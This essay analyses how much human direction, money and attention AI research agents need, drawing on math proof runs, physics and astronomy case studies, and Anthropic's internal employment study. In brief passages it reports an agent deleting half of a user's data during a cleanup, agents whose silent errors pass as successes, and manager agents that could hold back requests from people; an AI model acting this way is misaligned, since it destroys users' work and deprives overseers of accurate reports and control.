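The cheapest solution to Erdős problem 74 took five hours and cost $47, or $9.40 an hour. At that rate, running 50 agents continuously for nine days would cost about $100,000. The actual cost could be several times higher or lower, because it depends on the model and on how much text it reads and writes per hour.

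Failures add a lot to the cost of each success. The table's figures for OpenAI's October list combine the list's size with Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, assuming failed attempts cost the same as successful ones.

| Set of problems | Total cost | Results | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October list, about 4,000 problems | $400,000 to $4 million | 372 | about $1,100 to $11,000 |
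| Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures, all five models and repeated attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

These are reasonable prices for new mathematics. In the United States, $44,000 is roughly what a university pays a doctoral student for a year, and few students settle an Erdős conjecture in that time. But universities cannot easily move money from student pay to AI agents. A professor can often spend $50 on one attempt without approval, while $100,000 usually requires a grant, which takes months to apply for. By the time the money arrives, there may be a better model, or a company may have solved the problem.

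Free access helps with part of this. The first round of OpenAI's academic plan had places for at most 10,000 of up to 65,000 researchers. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced in November that the plan would grow to as many as 200,000. The next 50,000 grants go to the first eligible researchers to apply, and each covers ChatGPT Plus for the recipient and up to two colleagues. That is enough for a researcher to try many ordinary questions, but it does not pay for dozens of agents to run for days.

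The unmet demand is evidence that lack of access holds some researchers back, but applying for a free subscription is weak evidence of having a good problem ready. The lottery makes it possible to compare what the winners and losers of the first round publish over the next two years. If the winners publish noticeably more, access was limiting their research. If both groups publish about the same amount, free subscriptions were not what they needed most, although some of the losers may have bought their own.

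A researcher who has a good problem but cannot afford to run an agent on it needs money rather than more ideas. A funder could help by paying for long runs on short notice, perhaps after a small trial has shown some progress.

### Credit

Scientists also have to consider who will get the credit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports, under a headline quoting the claim "the method is ours", that the company later corrected the announcement to acknowledge Spanish researchers' contribution. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) names Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez Zoroa as the two central figures.

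Suppose a mathematician has spent five years on a method and thinks it is close to solving a famous problem. If the mathematician publishes the method now, a company with far more computing power might solve the problem first. The mathematician could keep the method secret, which prevents anyone else from giving it to an agent, or run an agent on the problem immediately. Fear of losing credit can therefore reduce or increase the number of tasks given to agents, and a few prominent disputes are not enough to show which effect is larger.

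A mathematician who does use an agent may also worry about how colleagues will see the result. The paper on invariant subspaces lists Claude as its author, which leaves little credit for whoever proposed the problem. In Xu's report, the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann says most journals allow authors to use AI in writing if they declare it, but few declare it. Some may forget, while others may expect reviewers to think less of their work.

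Career incentives also affect which problems researchers give to agents. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI saves them time, which they mostly put back into research, but they also reported a shift toward safer questions. A researcher who needs two papers before a contract ends has good reason to use an agent on a predictable analysis rather than a hard problem, even if they have plenty of ideas for hard ones. Researchers would attempt hard problems more often if employers and funders gave them credit for posing good questions and publishing careful failures.

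### Distrust

Many researchers who can afford an agent still hesitate to rely on one. Liao and colleagues surveyed 251 of the scientists on OpenAI's plan, and Xu reports that about 45% said the AI was less valuable because of the time they spent checking or correcting its answers. Some scientists also want to make certain decisions themselves, however good the agent is.

Galiani and colleagues give a good reason to be cautious about using agents. They distinguish loud failures, in which a program does not run or leaves out some of the results, from silent failures, in which it runs but returns a wrong value. Using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all of the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. Suppose that out of 100 programs from a chatbot, 10 fail loudly and 10 fail silently. An agent would reduce the failures from 20 to about 5, but those 5 would look like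 successes, so the researcher would not know which programs to distrust.

Agents that can change files can also do direct damage. In *The train has left the station*, Messing describes asking an agent to clean up some code and data and finding that it had deleted half of the data, which Messing eventually recovered. Agents often ask for permission before they act, which reduces this risk but takes up human attention. Users can turn off these requests, but then they lose the protection.

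This distrust is largely a response to a limit of the models. If agents made fewer silent errors, researchers could reasonably give them more work and check it less. Better safeguards would also help, such as letting an agent work only on a copy of the data. Urging scientists to be bolder would get agents more work, but it would also put more wrong results into the literature.

### Problems that nobody has written down

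An agent needs a clearly stated question, but many research questions exist only in somebody's head or as a few words in a notebook. Even published problems can be hard for an agent to use. Most of Aletheia's correct answers on the Erdős problems addressed a flawed or misread version of the question.

Writing a problem properly means defining the terms, stating what is already known and explaining what would count as an answer. A specialist might leave out an assumption because everyone in the field makes it, and an agent might then find a trivial solution that violates it. Other specialists would recognize the mistake at once, but finding it and running the agent again takes time.

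Language models can do much of this work when the information is already in print, as they did for Bolzano. If a biologist has only mentioned a question in conversation, the biologist first has to write down at least a rough version. A model can then expand it and return it with questions about anything unclear.

Some questions also need material that does not exist or that nobody has shared. The test on social science papers included ten tasks with insufficient data or code, and both agents correctly identified all ten. Somebody would have had to supply the missing material to make those results reproducible, because neither a more capable agent nor a clearer prompt could have made up for its absence.

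Unwritten problems are the clearest case of a shortage of human direction among these obstacles. An expert has a question that an agent may be able to answer, but nobody has decided to spend time describing it. Scientists on OpenAI's plan already do part of this work. Liao and colleagues found that when scientists develop a specific research question, they typically supply the question or idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. Once the question is clear, they could also ask an agent to try to answer it.

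## How much human guidance long research runs have needed

A scientist who has given an agent a clear question may still have to steer it. Short runs can need no steering, as was the case for most of OpenAI's October results. Runs that last days or weeks vary far more in how much they need, as the seven in the table illustrate. Few accounts of these longer runs count how often a person stepped in, so the table describes what people did when they stepped in.

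| Run | Who chose the problem | Where the approach came from | What people did during the run | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, August attempt | An Anthropic employee | A coordinating agent | Mostly sent encouragement | 54 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis, proof | Levent Alpöge | Alpöge at first, Claude later | Guided the mathematics until near the end | About six weeks |
| Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Agents, with ideas from human research | Unclear | 88 hours, plus 17 for formal verification |
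| Fermat's Last Theorem, formal proof | Anthropic | The published proof | One researcher directed the agents | 11 days |
| Finite simple groups, formal proof | Axiom Math | The published proof | Staff directed the agents | 24 days |
| Particle physics study | The researchers | A published analysis, then the agent's own tests | Approved changes to the main simulation | Not reported |
| Stellar spectroscopy study | The researchers | Their earlier work and the agents | Approved each milestone | Under a week, by their estimate |

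### An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis without an expert

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on one line in the complex plane, apart from a known set that mathematicians call trivial. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made a serious attempt at a mathematical problem with almost no mathematical guidance. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, was in charge. According to the software company MindStudio, he asked Claude for a genuine attempt and then mostly sent encouraging messages.

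Another agent provided the mathematical steering. According to Anthropic's record of the session, this coordinator did almost no mathematics itself and instead wrote briefs for sub-agents. Each brief set a target, named the mathematical objects to use and listed earlier reports to read. It also required a control case, which was a function or number system similar to the real one but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. Any argument that also "proves" the hypothesis for the control case must contain a mistake.

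The run did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a better bound on the zeros than any that people had found. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examine the result and work out how it related to earlier research. People therefore needed hardly any expertise to steer the run, but they did need some afterwards to establish what the agents had found.

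### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge guided the successful attempt himself. As a student, he had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later and had tried to learn every tool that might matter. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a related argument, to 16 November, with a proof of the generalized hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions.

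The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem. In that version the task is to limit how many points a curve can have over a finite number system. Stepanov built an auxiliary function that is zero at every one of those points, several times over. (The function x² is zero twice over at x = 0, because its derivative is zero there as well.) A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times over at each of N points, then:

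m × N ≤ D, so N ≤ D / m

If the degree D is 1,000, zeros of multiplicity m = 1 show only that there are at most 1,000 points, while m = 10 lowers the limit to 100. In practice, raising m also requires raising D, and the skill lies in making D grow more slowly than m.

Alpöge recognized OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method with only single zeros. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate for whole numbers, because that would take something like differentiating a whole number. The next task was to find a substitute for repeated zeros.

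Alpöge's main contribution was finding where to look. He had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified problem with manageable calculations, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. There they examined theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates one more repetition of a zero.

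At this point, Alpöge writes, Claude began to leave him "in awe". The proof works with a weighted sum over primes and their powers up to some size X, and Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which means a thousand lifts in a row for X = 1,000,000. Alpöge says this was one of tens of such moments and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits that he has little mastery of some of the advanced theory the proof relies on, and that he announced the result before mastering the mathematics around it.

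Alpöge supplied mostly research taste. He saw that a recent result resembled an old method, judged that the resemblance was worth pursuing, and picked a promising place to try it. Claude did much of the technical work, including parts that Alpöge could not have done without much more study.

Guidance can also make a proof worse. Alpöge warns that he may have built strange choices into the argument, and he expects shorter versions soon. The computer proof ran to about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that checks of it finished without errors and that a shortened version of about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the announcement. Some of the original length may have come from how Claude wrote the proof rather than from anything Alpöge asked for.

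### Whether the proof needed Alpöge

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, because Alpöge guided the work extensively for months. The timeline for this proof covers only about six weeks, although Alpöge had worked with Claude on other mathematics before that. Marcus is right that nobody got the proof just by asking for it, but Alpöge's guidance doesn't show that the model could not have found the proof without him.

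The August attempt is the closest available comparison, since the same company tried the same problem without an expert in charge and failed. But that run lasted 54 hours instead of six weeks, and its agents could not have used the argument that OpenAI released in October. The model may also have improved by November. Any of these differences could explain why only the later attempt succeeded.

Anthropic could settle much of this by giving the November model the October argument, a coordinating agent and the same amount of computing, but no guidance from a mathematician. The finished proof must not be in the model's training data. If several such runs made no progress, Marcus's view would look much stronger.

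Even a successful run would not show how much time Alpöge saved. If agents without a guide would have needed until the following summer, his expert guidance was not necessary for the proof, but it brought the proof forward by more than half a year.

### Formal proofs of known theorems

People can leave agents alone for much longer when the argument already exists. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles finished the proof in the 1990s, but nobody had a complete version that a computer could check until 2026. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote one in 11 days under a single researcher.

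The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, has a far longer proof. The human version takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days.

Mathematicians had already provided most of the direction for both theorems decades earlier. The theorem defines the exact goal, an agent can take each next step from the published proof, and a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. The agent can therefore discover its mistakes without asking anyone.

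The work still took more than translation, because Axiom's agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that had to be repaired before the proofs would pass a proof checker. But repairing a step in a known proof is much easier than deciding which proof to attempt. Alpöge gave most of his help with that decision, and neither of these projects required it. They are good evidence that one person can oversee a large, well-specified job, but weak evidence that one person could oversee work on an open problem.

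### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an internal system that such a flow can lose its smoothness within a finite time by developing a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a formal one in Lean.

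OpenAI's Navier-Stokes run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Formal verification took another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026). If every agent worked throughout the 88 hours, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. At $9.40 an hour, the rate for Erdős problem 74, the search would have cost about $8 million. The true cost could be very different, since OpenAI used another model.

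These figures measure computing, not human guidance. One person awake for all 88 hours could have given each agent about 32 seconds, so OpenAI's staff cannot have guided most of the agents individually. They could still have guided the run as a whole, for instance by choosing a strategy at the start or moving thousands of agents from one approach to another.

Much of the direction may have come from earlier human research, including the Spanish work that OpenAI later acknowledged. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) also reports an unresolved allegation by competing researchers at New York University and Anthropic that OpenAI used leaked details of their work. Even if the allegation is false, the Spanish work meant the agents did not have to invent the whole approach. The run is therefore much better evidence that agents can finish a promising line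 of attack than that they can find one unaided.

The result has held up. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the problem solved and reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. They had been working on a rival proof when OpenAI published.

### Two studies from ordinary research

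Famous problems attract unusual experts and budgets. Two case studies from late 2026 are closer to most scientists' work, and in both, people deliberately kept control.

In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to repeat a published simulation study for a planned particle collider. The study predicts how strongly the decays of two particles are correlated, which physicists can use to test whether quantum mechanics gives stronger correlations than any classical theory allows. The researchers first had the agent read the available papers and files, list anything ambiguous and then stop. They then gave it permission, in stages, to write the code, run small tests and produce the full simulation. The agent's four main values came within about 2% of the published ones. The researchers had told it not to use those values as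 targets, but no technical barrier stopped it from looking at them.

The researchers then asked the agent whether the detector distorts the measurement and, if so, why, a question with no published answer. Using 200,000 simulated events, the agent traced the largest part of the distortion to a rule that discards muons (heavier relatives of electrons) with too much other activity nearby. The rule removed more muons at some angles than at others, which changed the apparent correlation. The agent proposed explanations and built tests to distinguish between them. People judged whether the tests made physical sense, approved any change to the main simulation and chose which claims to publish.

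Gebran and Bentley (2026), in *AI Agents as a Research Team*, used a coordinating agent and eight specialist roles to build a network that predicts a star's spectrum from properties such as its temperature and chemical makeup. The coordinator proposed each milestone, the two researchers approved or changed it, and the specialists then did the work. The agents themselves caught a serious mistake in one evaluation, which had scaled the data differently from training. Matching the scales reduced the average error from about 0.024 to 0.0037. The agents also noticed an odd response to magnesium in cool stars, which the researchers decided to report as a possible problem that needs further testing.

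Neither team measured how many hours people spent on its project, so Gao and colleagues give no estimate of the speed-up. Gebran and Bentley estimate that the analysis, figures and first draft took less than a week, but they started with an existing database, notebooks and years of related research. They also point out that they had no human team to compare with.

Without those hours, nobody can work out how much human time the agents saved:

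speed-up in human time = hours people need without agents / hours people need with agents

Suppose the astronomy project would have taken two people 120 hours without agents. In the same week with agents, they could have spent 5 hours on instructions and approvals, which would be a 24-fold speed-up, or 60 hours, which would be only a twofold speed-up.

The missing hours also make it impossible to tell what limited the speed of the work. The agents might have spent most of the week computing, in which case faster computers would have helped, or they might equally have spent it waiting for approval.

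Gao and colleagues required permission for important changes because they wanted to keep people in control, so the approvals don't show that the agent needed human guidance. A count of rejections would be more useful. If people had overruled 30 of 100 proposals and the final result depended on those corrections, the guidance would clearly have mattered. If they had approved all 100 unchanged, the agent could probably have gone ahead without asking, although an occasional dangerous mistake might still justify the checks.

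Gebran and Bentley also base their description of the workflow on a summary that the coordinating agent wrote afterwards, without the original conversation logs. The summary could easily leave out small corrections and misunderstandings, which are needed to estimate how much human attention the agents took.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Much larger samples exist for programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

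A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction. It took about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user kept control of the details.

Novices got about five actions and 600 words of output from each instruction, while experts got 12 actions and 3,200 words. An expert here is someone who knows the task well, even if they can't program, such as an accountant who specifies exactly which rules a script must follow.

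Most of that gap seems to come from differences in what novices and experts work on. When Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% before the adjustment.

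The results for success are similar. Anthropic adjusted the rates in the table for the kind of task and user. A verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work that matches the request. Sessions "in trouble" showed clear signs of failure along the way, such as errors or repeated attempts.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
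| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts did only slightly better than intermediate users, so most of the benefit comes from a working grasp of the subject. Expertise seems to help most when something goes wrong, probably because an informed user can tell the agent what to try next.

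These comparisons may overstate the effect of expertise. The model that rated users' expertise read the same transcripts as the one that judged their success, and users who corrected Claude got higher ratings than users whom Claude corrected. A smooth session could therefore make the user look more expert. More knowledgeable users may also be more likely to ask for tests, which makes success easier to verify.

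The sample also leaves out sessions without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of use. People steer least in those sessions, so the 70% figure applies only to work where someone had chosen to stay involved. Most of the sampled sessions were about ordinary software, and a familiar kind of program needs less guidance than a research question nobody knows how to answer.

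An earlier Anthropic study of autonomy measured how long Claude Code runs and how often people let it act without approving each step. Both are useful measures of how often people interrupt an agent, but they can mislead about how much people guide it. An expert might spend an hour writing detailed instructions and then leave the agent alone for a day, while a novice might write one vague sentence and step in every few minutes. The expert's run would look more autonomous even though the expert gave far more guidance.

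### Whether expertise is needed or only helps

Expertise helps with many tasks but is not required for them. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of their coding sessions, and a person without mathematical training started and oversaw the run that improved a bound on the zeta function. It is less clear whether the hardest results required expertise. An expert guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Navier–Stokes proof drew on methods that experts had developed, but nobody has shown that a longer or more expensive search would have failed without this help.

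Money can partly replace expertise, because agents can try approaches that an expert would have ruled out. If a problem has 100 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and each costs $10,000 to test, agents that test them in random order will need about 50 attempts on average, costing roughly $500,000. If an expert can narrow the list to five that include the right one, the average falls to three attempts and $30,000. A large AI company might pay for the longer search, but a university department would need the expert.

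A larger budget doesn't help if the right approach is missing from the list. Alpöge's analogy with the toy setting may have been such an approach, or agents may have eventually found it themselves. Researchers could find out how common such cases are by giving three groups the same model, budget and set of open problems. A specialist would guide the first group, a graduate student from another field would guide the second, and only a coordinating agent would guide the third. The researchers would need to record every instruction and every hour of human time. If the specialist's group solved problems that the other two never solved even with ten times the budget, expertise would be necessary for those problems. If the other groups solved the same problems later or at greater cost, expertise would only save time and money.

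## How many agents one person can direct

The more often an agent needs a person, the fewer agents that person can direct at once. The best data on this come from Anthropic, which makes agents and uses them throughout its business. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and concluded that human attention has become the bottleneck for what its agents produce.

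### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The study draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, surveys, calendars, internal messages and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the ratio for research staff as 19 to 1.

These ratios do not mean that the average researcher keeps track of 19 agents. Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that an employee ran directly, but included the hours of every sub-agent in them. If an engineer gives a job to one agent, which splits it among ten sub-agents for an hour, the sub-agents alone add ten hours to the count, although the engineer has only one conversation to follow. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones. The ratios also assume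 that everyone works 40 hours a week, which is probably too low for many people at an AI company.

An agent was also waiting for a person about 80% of the time in these sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. The software blogger Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results by department:

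| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed speed, each engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read their share of the agents' weekly output, about 6.4 million words, and a week has only 168 hours. But nobody needs to read all of it, because much of what an agent writes is code, commands and drafts that it later replaces, and an engineer can often learn more about a program by running it than by reading it. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the reading that agents could create, and the amount people need to do could be far smaller.

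Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents. This "meta-work" includes planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and writing down how they should do a task. Its share of employees' Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that the number of guides employees had written for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500.

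The 22% comes from a program that sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes it as the share of employees' time, but a count of chats doesn't measure time. An engineer might set up a dashboard in one short chat and then look at it for an hour every day.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers faced the same problem two decades ago, when robots became independent enough for one person to operate several. They define a robot's neglect time as how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops too far, and fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time to measure a robot's independence, and fan-out as one way to measure how much of a person's attention it takes. Crandall, Goodrich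 and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used a similar idea to work out how many robots a person could manage in the free time that a more independent robot leaves.

For AI agents, the usual formula becomes:

fan-out = unattended working time / handling time + 1

Handling time is how long the person spends on an agent each time it stops, including reading its result, checking it and giving the next instruction. The fraction is the number of other agents the person can handle while one agent works alone, and the 1 counts that agent.

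If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's attention, one person can keep 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents busy. After attending to the first agent, the person spends 30 minutes on the other six, and by then the first needs attention again.

If the person starts 30 agents instead, going round all of them takes 30 × 5 = 150 minutes. Each agent works for 30 of those minutes and sits idle for the other 120, or 80% of the time. (The idle time includes the five minutes in which the person is dealing with it.) But the person still handles one agent every five minutes, just as with seven agents, so the amount of finished work is the same:

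| Agents started | Minutes between turns for each agent | Time each agent is idle | Runs finished per hour | Hours of agent work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 14% | about 5 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 35 | 14% | 12 | 6 |
| 30 | 150 | 80% | 12 | 6 |

With 30 agents, the example gives six hours of agent work per human hour and 80% idleness, the same figures as Anthropic's study. The match is a coincidence, because the example uses invented round numbers. But it shows that idleness is a poor measure of output, since someone with seven agents would also get six hours of work per human hour, with hardly any idleness.

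Most scientists are closer to the first row, since few run many agents at once. A person with three agents is busy for only 15 of every 35 minutes. Each additional agent, up to the seventh, would produce more work, so a shortage of assignments limits this person's output. Beyond seven, extra agents add nothing, and only more attention or agents that need less of it would help. The assignment and attention versions of the claim can therefore both be right, but about different people.

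Starting too many agents can even do harm, because each one spends most of its time waiting for the person directing them. A problem that needs ten rounds of work takes just under six hours with seven agents but 25 hours with 30. The delay matters little if the problems are unrelated, but a lot if the next experiment depends on the answer.

People also need time to remember what each agent was doing. If switching among 30 agents raises the handling time from five minutes to eight, the person finishes 7.5 runs an hour instead of 12. The simple formula leaves out this time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* treats the formula as an upper bound for vehicles that are alike and work independently, but research agents are often neither alike nor independent. Researchers are still working on better versions. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues,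 2025) presents one designed to take more account of the human operator.

### Whether idle agents matter

Leaving an AI agent idle wastes much less than leaving an expensive robot idle, because a waiting agent is little more than a saved conversation and uses almost no computing power until somebody replies. It can therefore make sense to start 30 agents and continue only with the ones that find something interesting.

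The 80% figure shows that Anthropic's employees started more agents than they could attend to promptly, but not that the company lost much as a result. Perhaps seven of an engineer's 30 agents are building features that customers need, while the other 23 are testing ideas that will probably lead nowhere. Hiring a second engineer to look after those 23 would greatly reduce the idle time but add very little of value.

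Hochstein makes a similar objection. He accepts that human attention is the bottleneck, but points out that the paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy is "genuinely important to the business". Idleness is easy to measure, and a company that charges for agents by the amount of work they do may care more about idle agents than its customers should.

The study's output figures are the best evidence that much of the agents' work was useful. Park puts engineers' commits (saved changes to the code) in August at 5.1 times the December 2025 level. Lawyers also processed more contracts, and sales staff closed more deals. If most of that work were worthless, contracts and sales would be unlikely to rise along with the amount of code.

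Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agents by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who had not. They counted someone as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison adjusts for lasting differences between people and for company-wide changes in each month. Engineers added much more code after they adopted agents, and the code did not seem to be worse. When the same person committed both agent-written code and their own to the same part of the codebase in the same month, the agent's code was about as likely to be deleted or reversed later as the person's.

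Still, the study warns that "tool adoption is not random". For example, an engineer might start using agents in the same month as a large new project, which would have led them to write more code anyway. The adjustments cannot remove that kind of coincidence. The study also warns that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact". Park adds that Anthropic did not release the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian report in which researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing.

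Even if agents caused the whole increase, it would reflect the average value of their work, while the objection is about the work that nobody gets round to. People presumably answer agents' most important requests first, so the work still waiting at the end of the day may be the least valuable. Anthropic could test this by giving some randomly chosen teams an extra person whose only job is to respond to waiting agents. Human attention was limiting valuable output if those teams ship clearly more useful software per employee than the others, but not if their agents are merely less idle.

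A randomized trial with social scientists outside the company gives reason to take the warning about adoption seriously. Lyttelton and colleagues' results are now reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not. But when a lottery gave two months of free access to 400 researchers who had not yet adopted them, those researchers did not submit or post more papers than the control group over the following six months. They did start 14% more empirical projects.

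The trial may understate how much agents help researchers produce papers. Six months is short for a paper in the social sciences, and some of the control group probably got agents themselves, since regular use among the social scientists surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October. The lottery winners were only moderately more likely to use AI for analysis, at 42% against 35%. But one would expect more projects and no more papers if agents speed up the start of a project while people remain the limit later on, when somebody has to interpret the results and write a convincing paper. Slow data collection or co-authors with other commitments could produce the same pattern, so the trial does not establish that limited human attention is the cause.

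### Attention from other people

The fan-out formula counts only the attention of the person who directs the agents, but other people may have to deal with what the agents produce. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, including the bottlenecks they met. One problem that came up is now called a "Claude grenade". 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, describes heavy users who send the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions or have Claude email the entire company. Such a message takes seconds to send, but each reader can need more than ten minutes to understand it. One exasperated colleague announced that they would read no more AI emails.

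If an email takes ten minutes to understand and goes to 50 people, they spend more than eight hours on it in total. The company may lose a full working day even though the sender saved time.

In the earlier example, suppose every run takes five minutes of a colleague's time as well as five from the person in charge. Each run then needs ten minutes of human attention, and the company can keep only 30/10 + 1 = 4 agents busy per employee instead of seven. The person in charge would not notice, because their own part still takes five minutes. A research group could have the same problem if one member produces drafts and analyses faster than the others can read them.

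Software that agents write can also take up people's attention for years, because someone has to maintain it. The operations director of a large law firm had planned to build a hiring dashboard with AI, but dropped the idea after adding up the costs.

These anecdotes from Anthropic's customers do not show how common such problems are, but they suggest that output per person can be a misleading measure. An engineer with five times as many commits may look five times as productive while colleagues spend much of their time on code review.

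### What lets one person direct more agents

One person can direct more agents if each agent works longer on its own. If the agents in the example ran for two hours instead of 30 minutes, one person could keep 120/5 + 1 = 25 of them busy. Cutting the handling time from five minutes to 75 seconds would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the two times matters. Someone with many agents therefore benefits a lot when each one ends a long run with a short, accurate account of what it did.

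Better models can work alone for longer, but people also have to be willing to let them. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, base their version of the formula on activity time, which is how long a robot can act before it needs a new command. This can be much longer than people are willing to leave it alone. An agent may be able to work all night while its user still checks on it every half hour, out of habit or because a mistake would be serious. Growing trust may be part of why the longest Claude Code runs nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic observed, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, that the increase was steady, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release.

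Agents could also ask fewer needless questions. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compares them to children who report an unopened juice box with as much urgency as a bleeding finger. Even trivial requests take up time, because the person has to look at each one to find out that it is trivial. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticized the usual way of calculating fan-out for ignoring such false alarms.

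Suppose half the stops in the example are unnecessary. An agent that skipped them would run for 60 minutes at a time instead of 30, and one person could direct 60/5 + 1 = 13 agents instead of seven. To do this, the agent has to identify which questions it can skip. Users can also get an uninterrupted hour from a worse agent by telling it never to ask questions, but they discover its wrong guesses only at the end.

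Agents can also manage other agents. Hochstein lists several examples from Anthropic, such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests by urgency and agents that review one another's output. If each of the seven agents that one person can handle directed seven more, 49 agents would be doing the work.

OpenAI's staff could not have individually guided most of the 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run, so other agents or ordinary software must have done most of the coordination.

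A layer of managing agents has drawbacks. An agent that decides which requests reach a person may hold back an important one without the person knowing. If a manager gets the goal wrong, all seven agents under it may spend the night on the wrong problem. Each manager might also need more than five minutes of attention, since it reports on the work of seven agents rather than one. If it needed 15 minutes every half hour, one person could direct only three managers and 21 workers.

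### Attention and capability together

Longer runs and fewer needless questions are mostly gains in capability. The agent has to recover from its own errors, notice when it is stuck and judge which decisions it can safely make alone. The attention version of the claim is therefore hard to separate from the view that models are the limit. In the example with enough agents to keep the person fully occupied:

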